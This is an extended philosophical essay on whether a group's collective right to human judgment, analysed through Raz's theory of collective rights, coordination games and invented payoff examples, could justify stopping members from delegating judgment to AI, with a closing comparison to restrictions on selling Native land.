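# Can a group's right to human judgment stop its members from handing that judgment to AI?

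## How reasonable delegation to AI can cost a group its judgment

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system form a judgment that a person or firm would otherwise have formed. A doctor delegates when she adopts a program's reading of a scan without making her own, and a law firm delegates when software does the first assessment of a contract that a junior lawyer used to do. People usually have good reasons to delegate, because the system is faster, cheaper and, on a growing number of tasks, better. But some abilities exist only at the level of a group, such as a profession's ability to catch its own errors or a public's ability to argue a question through. A group keeps such a shared capacity only while enough of its members keep using or renewing it, so delegation that hardly affects it when one person does it may destroy it when everyone does.

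Grey and Segerie (2025) call this outcome enfeeblement in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey of the dangers of AI. They write that each delegation looks rational in isolation, but together they leave people without the skill and judgment to manage alone. People then rely on AI more heavily, and past some point society may have dismantled too much to go back.

If reasonable delegation can cost a group its judgment, may the group stop its members from delegating, including those who want to? One answer appeals to what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls a collective right, which members hold together because their joint interest in a public good justifies a duty that no single member's interest would justify. The rival answer is that the group faces a coordination failure, meaning its members have ended up in a situation they like less than another they could have reached together. On that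 view, the problem is the lack of a rule, and appealing to rights does not fix it.

### The argument in steps

Both answers start from the same argument.

1. Each delegation is reasonable. The member who delegates gains more than she loses.
2. Each delegation slightly weakens a shared capacity, because the member stops practising the judgment or stops passing it on.
3. The loss falls mostly on others. The member keeps the whole gain and bears a sliver of the damage.
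4. Added up over the group, the losses exceed the gains.
5. So the group ends in a state that no member wanted, although no member chose badly.

Step 2 assumes that judgment needs exercise, an idea much older than AI. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), objected to governments that run too much of people's lives partly because people acquire judgment by managing their own affairs. He thought progress could reduce the need for practical judgment but never remove it, and he did not want difficulties kept up for their own sake, "as hunters preserve game, for the exercise of pursuing it". The argument about AI also needs the premise that people will always need some practical judgment. If machines became so reliable that nobody had to check them, a group could lose the ability to check them without any practical loss.

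Step 3 depends on the capacity being a public good, meaning that every member of a group can benefit from it and one member's use leaves no less for the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* distinguishes an engineering degree, which is a private good because a university can refuse to teach someone, from the benefits of living among educated people, which go to everyone, including those who never studied. Similarly, a doctor's skill at reading scans is her own, but a profession full of such doctors protects patients who will never meet most of them. People produce that wider benefit as a by-product of effort they make for themselves, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues about learning in general, and when AI removes the private reason for the effort, the wider benefit is lost too.

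Firms face the same trade-off. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, points out that a firm that cuts an entry-level job keeps all the savings, while every firm that might have hired the future expert shares the loss. Lovett presents the depletion of a whole profession as a prediction that nobody has yet observed. Similarly, only evidence can show whether, and how far, people who rely on AI answers are already losing shared knowledge.

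Step 4 gets the least attention, and it does not follow from the earlier steps, because a loss can be real and fall mostly on others but still be smaller than the gains.

### Mill's nine-hour day

Mill described the structure in a passage on factory hours. He supposed, leaving open whether it was true, that workers on a ten-hour day would all be better off working nine hours for the same or nearly the same wages. He thought the shorter day would not spread by itself, even though everybody would prefer it, because a worker who refused the tenth hour while others worked it would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages.

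Suppose the whole class has agreed on nine hours. Nine hours then earn what ten used to, so anyone who works a tenth hour gets the old day's wages plus an hour's pay. The more workers keep to the agreement, the more a worker gains by breaking it. Mill granted that a few such people would do no harm, and he preferred a custom of nine hours that anyone was free to depart from. But he doubted that the custom would hold, because so many would take the extra hour that the rest would soon have to follow, and everyone would end up working long hours for the old pay.

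A law could break this pattern without overruling anybody's view of his own interest. It would act on a view the workers already held, by guaranteeing each of them that his competitors would do the same. Mill nevertheless did not recommend the law. He wrote that nobody in Britain had demanded it and that he would not have supported it in the circumstances of the time. He wanted an example of a kind of case that his fellow economists had neglected. In the rest of the chapter, he puts the burden of proof on whoever asks government to interfere.

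Mill's example contains two problems that need different solutions. At one point he says that each worker would find it in his interest to stop at nine hours if he could be sure that all the others would, so the worker lacks only trust. At another point he says that each worker gains by working longer than the others. Trust then makes the problem worse, because a worker who is sure the others will stop has even more reason to work a tenth hour.

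Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, credits the economist Amartya Sen with distinguishing the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance problem in 1967. In a prisoner's dilemma, which Sen called the isolation paradox when it involves many people, each member does better by delegating, no matter what the others do, yet all do worse when all delegate. In an assurance problem, each member would refrain from delegating if sure that enough others would too, so members are willing to refrain but don't trust one another to do so.

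### Three groups of a thousand members

Much depends on the size of the loss, as an example with made-up numbers shows. A group has 1,000 members, each of whom gains 10 by delegating.

Suppose each delegation takes 0.03 from every member, including the one who delegates. She gains 10 and loses 0.03 by delegating, so she comes out 9.97 ahead whatever the other 999 do. If all the members reason this way, they all delegate, and each gains 10 but loses 1,000 × 0.03 = 30, which leaves her at −20. If no one had delegated, each would be at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each delegation brings one member 10 and causes a total loss of 30 across the group.

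The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined *k* as the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by holding back together even if everyone else carries on. Here *k* is 334. If 334 members hold back and 666 delegate, those who hold back end up at −19.98, slightly better than the −20 each would get if everyone delegated. The 666 who delegate end up at −9.98, so the coalition benefits its members but benefits those outside it more. Schelling also warned against trusting *k* where the population is open. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, other whalers can't gain by holding back, however many of them do so. A group is in the same position if outsiders can also wear down its shared capacity.

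Next, suppose that a member who holds back gets 12 if at least 600 others hold back and 0 otherwise, while a member who delegates always gets 10. Checking each other's work in a small field might be like this, since careful reading is worth the trouble only if enough colleagues also read carefully. The group now has two stable outcomes. If everyone holds back, each gets 12 and nobody wants to switch. If everyone delegates, each gets 10 and nobody wants to switch, because a lone holdout gets 0. A member will hold back only if she thinks the chance that at least 600 others will do so is above 10/12, or about 83 percent. This is an assurance problem. The group can stay in the worse outcome for years even though no member wants to cheat, and a believable announcement might be enough to move it to the better one. Hammond's version is more fragile because holding back is worthwhile only if every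 other member does it.

In the last group, each delegation reduces every member's total by 0.005. Everyone delegates, as in the 0.03 group, and each ends with 10 − 5 = 5. The shared capacity may be gone, but every member is better off without it, so it doesn't need protecting. Hammond makes the general point that the paradox disappears when it is best for everybody to deviate.

| | Each delegation costs every member 0.03 | Holding back pays 12 if 600 others do it, otherwise 0 | Each delegation costs every member 0.005 |
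|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's result if all hold back | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Each member's result if all delegate | −20 | 10 | 5 |
| A single member's best choice | Delegate | Hold back if enough others will | Delegate |
| Type of situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem | No failure |

In a group of 1,000, universal delegation does more harm than good if each delegation causes every member a loss of more than 0.01. No member can tell from her own affairs whether her group is harmed, because delegating leaves her ahead either way, by 9.97 in the harmed group and 9.995 in the one that benefits. An outside observer can do little better, because both groups show universal delegation and declining capacity. Somebody has to measure the loss to tell them apart.

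Behaviour is an equally poor guide to whether a group lacks trust or willingness. Schelling's title refers to ice hockey players who went without helmets. One of them told *Newsweek* in 1969 that he did so only because the others did, and that if the league made helmets compulsory "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind", which describes an assurance problem. But many players also believed that a helmet would put its wearer at a disadvantage, which points to a prisoner's dilemma, and players could be expected to go without helmets in either case.

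A formal model of AI use has a similar dividing line. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) analyses a game in which pairs of people produce joint work by their own effort, with AI, or not at all. Using AI takes less effort, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because later models train on what earlier models wrote. For tasks that people would do anyway, a mild decline in quality leads everyone to use AI, and welfare changes by the effort saved minus the quality lost, which can be positive or negative. The paper proves that AI always leaves the population worse off if the decline is steep enough that some people keep doing these tasks themselves. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The loss in this model comes from worsening AI output rather than from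 any decline in people's abilities, so the model supports the argument's structure but gives no evidence for step 2.

A remedy may need to keep only some of a group's members judging. Hammond's example is voting, where it is rarely worth having every citizen turn out, and a profession might likewise stay safe with a few hundred members who can work unaided. A remedy should also allow for the opposite problem, in which people's reluctance to delegate leaves the group worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation with AI help, people's distrust of algorithms and wish to make their own decisions kept the group from an outcome that was better for all.

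### Hila's model of delegating and verifying

The payoffs in the three examples are assumptions. Hila (2026) tries to show in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* how a population of ordinary users might arrive at the bad payoffs.

The model begins with a single user deciding how much to check an AI system's output. Hila distinguishes five strategies. The most careful user challenges the output and accepts a conclusion only after rebuilding the reasons for herself. Other users develop the result jointly with the system over several turns, audit it before use, or check it only when the stakes are high. The least careful accept it by default and look again only when an error becomes obvious, which Hila calls instrumental delegation. Users move between strategies depending on how competent the system seems, how visible its errors are, and how much work checking takes. Someone who trusts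 the system early and cares mainly about output tends to settle into default acceptance, because fluent answers hide the errors that would have led her to check more.

Hila then moves from the user to the population in three ways. Individual habits may simply add up, with nobody responding to anybody else. People may watch and talk to one another, so that local customs form. Or institutions may step in with disclosure rules, audits and penalties. Where habits add up without talk or rules, Hila expects what the paper calls delegation lock-in: once most people have stopped checking, those who still check fall behind and give it up too. A user's payoff in this account is

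U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take, and *r* the benefit of doing as others do. Beyond some level of adoption, *P* falls, because undetected errors multiply and users lose the ability to spot them. Delegation stays attractive to the individual all the same, since it takes so little effort and everyone else is doing it.

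The trap depends heavily on Hila's assumptions. The prisoner's dilemma follows from a stipulated ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: a lone delegator among careful users, a careful user among careful users, a delegator among delegators, and a lone careful user among delegators. Hila offers no data or simulation to show that real users face this dilemma. Hila also assumes that quality falls, and the formula leaves open whether it falls faster than the benefit of company rises. The 0.03 group and the 0.005 group differ on this same point.

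The prisoner's dilemma also doesn't quite fit the behavior Hila describes. In a true prisoner's dilemma, careful users would stop checking whatever others did. Hila's careful users stop because the majority already has, so some of them might have kept checking if more people around them did, which is closer to an assurance problem. Hila does use a coordination game, but for small groups deciding whether to disclose their use of AI. The difference affects the remedy, because conversation among users could be enough for people who lack only assurance, whereas Hila recommends both conversation and norms that institutions enforce. Hila also allows for a mixed outcome in which a stubborn minority of careful users keeps the lock-in from becoming complete.

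### Rules, taxes, agreements and rights

Economics has familiar remedies for the group whose members each lose 0.03 per delegation. A rule against delegating lifts every member from −20 to 0. A tax can do the same if it equals the harm that one delegation does to the other 999 members, which is 29.97, because nobody will pay that for a private gain of 9.97. In the 0.005 group, the same formula gives a tax of 4.995, which members will pay while they go on delegating, as they should. Unlike a flat prohibition, a tax also lets a member delegate when doing so is worth 40 to them, perhaps because a disability makes the unaided task very hard. But whoever sets the tax must know the size of the harm. An agreement requires less knowledge, and it can be enough where members would refrain if they were sure that others would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, for the reasons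 Mill gave.

All of these interfere with choices that adults make freely, and many economists presume against such interference. In *Coercion, Contract and the Limits of the Market*, Basu (2007) states this presumption as the principle of free contract: government should not stop a voluntary deal that harms no one outside it. A single delegation seems to pass this test because it does negligible harm to any one outsider.

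Neeman (1999), in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, explains why people cannot defend a choice by pointing out that its own harm is negligible. An employer offers each worker a tiny bonus for promising never to join a union. Each worker is right to sign, since one signature will not destroy the union. But once most have signed, the union can no longer protect them, and the employer can cut pay to the least they will accept. Neeman makes the same case against selling votes, and concludes that society may do well to limit what individuals can sign away. Such a limit resembles a group waiver, a rule that lets only the group, not a single member, give up a protection. Neeman's argument weighs gains and losses and does not give the workers any right as a group.

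The sceptic's strongest argument is that where the losses from delegation exceed the gains, that alone justifies interference, and where they do not, a right that still forbade delegation would leave every member worse off. A defender of the right might reply that a duty owed to fellow members changes what people want to do. Hammond describes how an extra satisfaction in cooperating could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, and members who believed they owed it to one another not to delegate might feel that satisfaction. But people can feel the same loyalty to a good rule, or to a promise they have made. So the case for a collective right to human judgment has to show what a right adds to a rule, a tax or an agreement.

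## Raz's collective rights and whether they bind members

Joseph Raz's account of collective rights, the most influential of its kind, builds on his definition of rights in general. In *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom* (1988, first published 1986), Raz holds that someone has a right when part of her well-being, which he calls an interest, is important enough, other things being equal, to justify putting other people under a duty. Raz also requires that the holder be either a being whose well-being matters for its own sake or an artificial person, such as a company, since only these can have rights.

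On this definition a right is a reason for a duty, but duties can also exist for other reasons. In Raz's example, if children have a right to education, someone has a duty to educate them. That duty could also exist without the right, for instance if the only reason for it were that employers need trained staff. Likewise, a radiologist might have a duty to read some scans herself because her contract says so. Someone would have a right to her reading them only if that person's interest in it were weighty enough to justify the duty.

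Raz adds that some ways of serving people's interests are praiseworthy without being anyone's duty. He also holds that an interest creates a right only if the required conduct "makes a significant difference" to that interest. This is a problem for any right against delegation, because a single delegation makes hardly any difference to anyone.

### Outweighed rights and new duties

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin popularized the idea that rights are trumps. Raz replies that rights rest on people's interests, so they can't automatically override other considerations that also rest on people's interests. People have a right to free expression but no right to libel others, because in that case the interest in reputation outweighs the interest in expression. A right doesn't exist if opposing considerations outweigh the interest behind it in every case, but if they do so only in some cases,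 the right exists and fails to support some of the duties it might have supported.

Unlike ordinary reasons, duties have what Raz calls "pre-emptive force", meaning that they replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. Someone with a duty to obey an authority doesn't go over the merits of each instruction again. This can be true even when the matter is trivial, and Raz accepts that both rights and duties can be trivial.

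Raz also thinks that an old right can create new duties when circumstances change. He argues that because modern states have enormous bureaucracies, the right to take part in politics now obliges governments to publish their plans before deciding on them. English law contained no such duty when he wrote, but he considered it a moral duty and thought the right gave Parliament or the courts a reason to make it a legal one. He says something similar about universities, trade unions and football clubs, where some officials make the rules and others carry them out. In such bodies, a right is often a reason to impose a duty rather than proof that the duty already exists.

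A right to human judgment could follow this pattern. Suppose patients have always had a right to a medical profession that catches its own errors. When every doctor read her own scans, there was no need for a duty to keep reading them. Once software reads most scans, the same right might require hospitals to keep enough doctors in practice. It would stop supporting that duty if the software became so reliable that nobody had to check it. A doctor who left her scans to software before any hospital or professional body had made a rule about it might not breach any duty, although the right would be a reason to make the rule.

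### Three conditions for a collective right

In the next chapter of his book, Raz sets three conditions for a collective right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes them in full.

First, the right must exist because the interests of human beings justify holding somebody to a duty. For human judgment, this means that people must be better off in some way because their profession, firm or public can still judge for itself. The dignity of human judgment can't ground the right if nobody benefits. Raz accepts that some duties aren't based on anyone's interests, but he thinks that no rights correspond to them.

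Second, people must have these interests as members of a group, the interests must be in a public good, and the right must be a right to that good. A radiologist's interest in keeping up her own skill doesn't qualify, but her interest in having colleagues who will catch her mistakes does. If the group is the profession, a duty to keep reading scans is a member duty, which falls on the group's own members. If the group is the patients, the doctors are outsiders, so the same duty is an outsider duty and most objections to member duties don't apply. Raz also lets the interests of people outside the group strengthen a right, as the public's interest in news strengthens a journalist's right to protect her sources.

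Third, each member's interest in the good must be too weak to justify the duty on its own. *Group Rights* gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways can't oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might.

Raz writes that collective rights represent the cumulative interests of many individuals, and that both the existence and the strength of such a right depend on the size of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of public services in a minority's language. These services cost money, so it seems implausible to ignore how many people speak the language when deciding whether they have a right to them. But many people value rights because rights protect the individual from the sum of everybody else's interests. Réaume, a theorist of group rights, and others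 object to creating a right by adding up such interests.

### The arithmetic of the third condition

Raz puts no numbers on his third condition and does not connect it with free-riding (enjoying a public good while leaving others to maintain it), so the following derivation is not his. It uses the invented group of 1,000 members, in which each member gains 10 by delegating and each delegation takes 0.03 from every member. Two of the members are Anna and Ben.

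Anna is 9.97 better off if she delegates, so she has no reason of her own to hold back. This is the free-rider problem. Suppose Ben tells Anna she owes it to him not to delegate. His interest in her holding back is 0.03, and the duty would leave her 9.97 worse off, so his interest can't justify the duty. This is Raz's third condition. Anna's own reason to hold back and Ben's demand both fail because one person's stake in one delegation is tiny compared with what Anna gains by it.

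When Anna delegates, the other 999 members together lose 29.97, about three times what she would lose under the duty. Their combined interest might justify the duty, in which case Raz's first condition holds too.

In general, let *c* be what a member gains by delegating, *d* the loss that each delegation causes every member, and *N* the number of members. The group has a prisoner's dilemma when

d < c < N·d

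and, if interests simply add up, it meets Raz's first and third conditions when

2d < c < N·d

The 2 appears because Ben's loss, *d*, has to be smaller than Anna's net gain, *c* − *d*. The two tests differ only when a single delegation seriously harms one person. If each delegation caused every member a loss of 6, Anna would still gain a net 4 by delegating, so the group would still face a prisoner's dilemma. But Ben's loss of 6 would exceed her gain of 4, and he would have an ordinary individual right against her.

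The arithmetic also makes Raz's remark about size precise. If each delegation takes 0.03 from every member, whatever the group's size, then universal delegation leaves each member 0.01 better off in a group of 333 but 0.02 worse off in a group of 334. So only the larger group could have the right. Schelling's *k*, the smallest coalition that gains by holding back together, was also 334 in this example, for the same reason.

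All this assumes that small interests add up to a large one. Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, considers two ways this might happen. Sharing an interest might make the interest itself weightier, which Preda finds implausible, comparing it to an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note and the result is only louder. Or protecting a shared interest might secure more units of the same modest value, as 999 × 0.03 assumes. Preda finds this more plausible, citing Raz, since we may have a duty to save many people from paralysis rather than save one person's life. But paralysis is a disaster for each person who suffers it, and a loss of 0.03 is not, so someone could reasonably add up cases of paralysis and refuse to add up such small losses.

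If Anna holds back, she spares Ben a loss of only 0.03, which hardly counts as the significant difference that Raz requires. A defender can answer that universal delegation makes each member lose 30, but that loss results from everyone's conduct, and a duty on Anna concerns only hers. But if a professional body makes and enforces a rule for all 1,000 members, it lifts Ben from −20 to 0. The clearest duty under the right would therefore fall on whoever can make the rule, just as the clearest duty to pedestrians falls on the city. Anna's own duty would then be to keep a rule that the body had the authority to make.

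### Whose right it is

The political theorist Peter Jones distinguishes two ways a group can have a right. On the corporate view, the group itself holds the right, as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the collective view, the members hold the right jointly, and the moral standing behind it is theirs as individuals. Raz's three conditions are the leading statement of the collective view, which doesn't assume that a profession has moral standing apart from its members.

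The difference between joint and corporate rights matters when membership changes. The philosopher Dwight Newman points out that if a group's members hold a right jointly, its holder changes whenever someone joins or leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument and replies that this may matter little in practice if later members have much the same interests. But much of the harm from delegating judgment to AI may come later, to people who have not yet joined. A corporate right held by the medical profession would cover the doctors of 2050, because it would still be the same profession. Under a right held jointly by today's doctors, the interests of those future doctors would count as outside interests until they joined.

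Raz's view of group rights varied. In his 1994 lecture *Rights and Politics*, he says that group rights belong to groups, not individuals. He says they are justified immediately by the group's interest and ultimately by the good that serving this interest does for individuals. This position is closer to the corporate view than his three conditions are. His 1990 paper with Avishai Margalit had already described group interests as connected to members' interests but not reducible to them.

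### Duties on the group's own members

A right to a shared capacity could mean that outsiders must not destroy it or that members must maintain it. Most writers who accept group rights are much more comfortable with duties on outsiders than with duties on members.

Denise Réaume's view concerns what she calls participatory goods, which people can enjoy only by taking part in them together, such as friendship, a team game or a shared language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that any right to such a good must be a group right. But she does not let the group compel its own members to produce the good. If it could, a linguistic minority could force reluctant members to speak the language, a duty Réaume considers unacceptably onerous. Some participatory goods also exist only if people take part willingly. The rights she defends are therefore held against outsiders,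 who must leave the group's activity alone and may have to help provide the conditions for it.

Réaume's argument applies better to some kinds of judgment than to others. A public's ability to argue a question through is like a language, because it exists only if people take part, and forcing them might spoil it. A profession's ability to catch errors is more like clean air, because patients benefit from it without taking part. A radiologist who reads a scan grudgingly still protects the patient if she reads it properly. The radiologist's duty is also lighter, since a rule about scans covers only part of a working day, while a duty to speak a language can affect a person's whole life. Because Réaume's objection concerns how heavy the duty is, it may defeat some duties on members but not others.

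The political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the larger society, from internal restrictions, which let it control its own members. He is sympathetic to cultural minorities and indigenous peoples but reluctant to accept internal restrictions, because people do not choose their ethnicity or first language and cannot leave those groups as they might leave a club. Tennis clubs and political parties routinely make decisions that bind their members, and few people see that as a threat to liberty.

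Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, gives a reason to think that professions may be less like clubs than they seem. He accepts that a golf club may expect its members to share the values that make golf possible, provided that they can leave without losing much. Academics also join by choice, but many would lose a great deal by leaving because the work they care most about is hard to do anywhere else. Marmor concludes that the less voluntary a group is, the weaker its right to impose its values. He also asks why academia should have a right to preserve the values that it happens to have now. On that reasoning, a profession might be able to insist that its members remain capable of judgment, but it would have a much weaker case for insisting on today's methods.

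Marmor mainly objects to duties to value things. He thinks that a right to a common good such as a flourishing culture would require other people to share the values that make it good, and that a liberal society should leave people to choose their own values. This objection mostly doesn't apply to rules against delegation, because a lawyer can assess a contract herself while thinking the exercise a waste of time, and Marmor has no objection in principle to duties to do valuable things. He also accepts that groups may use their common resources in ways that some members dislike. He thinks that a minority may not impose a dress code on its members by direct social or legal pressure, but may tie subsidies for schooling or recreation to the dress code. By the same logic, a professional body could more easily justify offering paid training in unaided work than punishing members for using AI.

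Preda's objection is more basic than the weight of the duty. *Group rights and shared interests* argues that shared interests alone do not produce a group right, because many people's interests can together justify a duty without those people holding one right jointly. One resident's interest in clean air is probably not enough to oblige a factory to stop polluting, yet it is natural to say that each resident has a right to clean air. Joint holding also has the odd result that, if a right needed every one of its holders, the cyclists' right to a cycle path would disappear when one cyclist moved away. So a right to a shared capacity may be a bundle of individual rights. For Preda, a group right requires an interest that belongs to the group itself, which brings back the corporate view.

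Duties on members raise a further problem. If all the members of a group jointly hold a right against each member, then each member is one of the holders of a right against herself, and people usually assume that nobody can hold such a right. Preda gives the example of Irish. Many people in Ireland speak it reasonably well and would like it to survive, but most of them speak English every day. If all Irish speakers jointly had a right that Irish speakers use the language, the reluctant ones would have a right against themselves. If only the active speakers held the right, it would no longer be a right of the whole group.

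A defender of member duties could accept this and say that the other 999 members hold the right against Anna. The 29.97 fits this view because it already leaves out her own loss. Every member would then owe a duty to all the others, under 1,000 overlapping rights, each with a slightly different set of holders. Preda is right that none of these is a single right of the whole group, but Anna would still owe the others a duty, and she would not have to hold a right against herself.

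The corporate view offers another solution, since a group that is distinct from its members can have rights against them, but it doesn't suit every group. A union or a university has rules, officers and a way of reaching decisions, and it plausibly has interests of its own. Preda denies that scattered people united only by a common interest have moral rights as a group, and people who happen to use the same chatbots seem to be in that position. So groups without an organisation to protect their judgment also find it hardest to claim a right to it.

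Raz's view of personal autonomy also limits what a group may ask. Raz holds that leading an autonomous life is part of a person's well-being, so people have an interest in not having others run their lives for their supposed good. A rule meant to keep Anna's mind sharp by stopping her from delegating would conflict directly with this interest. A rule that stopped her because her delegation harms 999 others would not be paternalistic, but her interest in deciding for herself would still count against the rule. In the example, this interest would have to be worth more than 20, on top of the 9.97 she already gives up, to outweigh what the others lose.

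Autonomy can also support the duty. Raz argues in *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986) that autonomy requires acceptable options, and that providing them depends on collective goods. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who hasn't simply read the software's report only while enough doctors can still give one. So Anna's freedom to delegate can reduce someone else's freedom to choose a human judge. Raz's emphasis on autonomy therefore doesn't rule out duties on members, though it makes heavy ones much harder to justify.

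### The coordination objection

Even if member duties make sense, it may be pointless to call them duties under a right, because the right is the same cost-benefit calculation a regulator would make and always gives the same answer. In the arithmetic above, the collective right exists when each delegation costs every member more than 0.01, and a regulator who added up costs and benefits would step in at the same point. In the group where each delegation costs every member 0.005, there is no right and no case for a rule. A member for whom delegating is worth 40 has no duty to hold back, because holding back would cost her more than her delegating would cost the others. Under a tax of 29.97, she would likewise pay and go on delegating.

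Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, supports this objection from within the philosophy of rights. Preda points out that on Raz's account one first weighs an interest against everything that opposes it, and there is a right only if the interest is strong enough to justify a duty. But if interests justify duties directly, it is unclear what the right adds. Preda also argues that such a right can disappear when the duty becomes too burdensome. If saving a drowning child would demand too much of the only bystander, the bystander has no duty, so on Raz's view the child has no right against the bystander. Preda thinks it more plausible that the child keeps the right and that the bystander is justified in infringing it. People appeal to rights to say that others owe them something whatever the circumstances. On Preda's reading, Razian rights don't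 provide that, so their supporters might as well argue for the interests directly.

The objection also concerns how members would behave. Suppose all 1,000 members learn that they have a collective right to human judgment and that each owes it to the others not to delegate. Anna still gains 9.97 by delegating. If members act on their gains, they all end up at −20, even though their rights are intact. Marmor notes that a prisoner's dilemma needs some kind of sanction, and declaring a right doesn't create one. A legislature or a union can impose a sanction, and can justify it by the fact that the losses exceed the gains, without mentioning rights.

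The claim that rights change nobody's incentives is too strong for an assurance problem, where members would refrain from handing their judgment to AI if they trusted one another to do the same. If they all publicly accepted that they owed this to one another, they might gain that trust. But a credible announcement that didn't mention rights could have the same effect.

### Four things a right might add

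Defenders of a collective right can claim that it does at least four things that a net benefit alone does not.

A group's right could help justify enforcement. Many policies would raise a group's total welfare, but few people think that a union may fine its members for every act that lowers it. If Anna owes it to the other members not to hand her judgment to AI, a penalty holds her to a duty she already had. This fits Raz's view that rights give institutions a reason to impose duties. The right would also affect incentives indirectly if it led members to accept penalties they would otherwise have refused. The claim that the right matters in these ways would look weak if groups enforced their rules just as firmly, and met just as little resistance, when they defended them purely as good policy.

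A right might also give members standing to complain. Anna lowers the total when she breaks a sensible rule, but if she owes her colleagues a duty to follow it, she also wrongs them, and they can object on their own behalf. This claim is less vulnerable to Preda's criticism than the others, because Preda agrees that a duty justified by someone's interest is owed to that person. Still, it would be strange for Ben to make this complaint alone, since he has lost only 0.03 and his interest can't justify the duty by itself. The complaint seems to belong to the members together, so they probably need a union, a court or a committee to bring it for them.

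Under group waiver, only the group can give up a protection. Raz observes that a person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, but the person who made it can't release herself. Likewise, if the other 999 members jointly hold the right against Anna, she can't excuse herself from the duty, and Ben can't excuse her alone. This would block the kind of bargain that Neeman describes, in which an employer buys workers' protection one worker at a time. In his argument about indigenous land, Allen Buchanan defends a similar limit on what individual members may sell. A statute can also forbid such bargains, but the right would let the members acting together, rather than a regulator, lift the ban. That requires a way for them to decide, which loosely connected groups lack.

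The most disputed claim is that a right resists small trade-offs. Suppose Anna has an exhausting week, and delegating is worth 31 to her instead of 10. The losses to all 1,000 members total 30, so her gain exceeds them by 1. If her duty has the pre-emptive force that Raz describes, she may not be entitled to reopen the question every time the gain slightly exceeds the losses. Zanghellini's *Raz on Rights* (2017) defends a related idea, that Raz's theory has room for rights that take precedence over conflicting considerations because of the kind of reason they provide, not just its weight.

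But Raz also says that respect for persons gives rights no more weight than the interests they rest on, so it is hard to see why a duty should survive when the interests against it are stronger. Preda considers treating rights as exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard certain other reasons, but finds this hard to reconcile with grounding rights in well-being.

Raz's more practical argument is that rights are intermediate conclusions, which people can share and act on without going back to ultimate values each time, even when they disagree about those values. This would help a group that is trying to protect its judgment, because nobody can measure a loss of 0.03 precisely, and a group that reopened the question whenever a member was tired would soon have no rule left. But the group's first estimate may be wrong. If each delegation really causes every member a loss of only 0.005,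 a right that shuts out small adjustments will keep members to a duty that leaves all of them worse off, and the firmer the right, the longer they will take to discover the mistake.

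## Native land and shares that members may not sell

The United States has twice divided a Native group's common property among its members and set a date after which each member could sell. It did this with tribal land in 1887 and with shares in Alaska Native companies in 1971. The date for the land arrived, and members lost most of the land they had received. Congress changed the law on the shares before their date arrived and created a group waiver, under which members can sell only after their company's shareholders vote to allow it.

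### Ninety million acres

The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president break up reservations into individual plots, with 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it, and then gave the owner full title. The policy was meant to end common ownership, and President Theodore Roosevelt praised it in 1901 as "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

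In 1934 John Collier, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, told Congress that Indian landholdings had shrunk from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. About 60 million of the 90 million acres lost were "surplus", the government's word for whatever remained once each member had a plot. The government opened this land to settlers or obtained it from tribes that had little power to refuse, so most of the loss did not result from members' decisions to sell.

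The rest of the loss, about 27 million acres, came from the individual plots and was roughly two-thirds of all the land members had received. Members did not choose all of this loss either, so 27 million acres is an upper limit on what they sold by choice. From 1906 the Interior Department could end the trust early for owners it judged competent, and in the years after 1917 it issued thousands of full titles to people who had not asked for them. Full title made the land taxable, and many owners lost their plots because they could not pay the tax. Other owners lost land to fraud, and officials sold plots that several heirs had inherited together.

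Only the sales that owners chose to make resemble delegation to AI, because in both cases each person has a good reason to act and the group bears the result. These sales fit the argument only if the sellers would have preferred a rule that stopped everyone from selling. A family that sold its plot to buy food might have wanted to sell regardless of what its neighbours did.

### Why a group might forbid sales

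The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *The Role of Collective Rights in the Theory of Indigenous Peoples' Rights* (1993), defends collective land rights as the solution to a collective action problem. Suppose every member of a tribe owns a plot that an outsider will buy, and every member wants the land to stay together because their way of life depends on it. If only one member sells, that member gets the money and still enjoys a nearly intact reservation. If the neighbours are selling too, keeping the plot preserves very little. Either way the member has a reason to sell, although everyone would rather nobody did. If only the group can decide to sell, no member has to guess what the others will do.

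A ban on sales works whether members face a prisoner's dilemma or only lack assurance that others won't sell, so it is useful when nobody knows which problem they have.

The Canadian legal scholar Malcolm Lavoie, in *Why Restrain Alienation of Indigenous Lands?* (2016), also explains sale restrictions by what one owner's sale does to the rest of the community. The seller keeps the price, while everyone else is left with a smaller territory and less control over it. The economist Mukesh Eswaran's model in *The Wrongs of Property Rights* (2023) shows that communal property can leave people better off, despite the standard argument for private property that owners look after land better when they keep the proceeds. Whether a particular community is better off depends on how much its members value what they share and how much income they give up for it.

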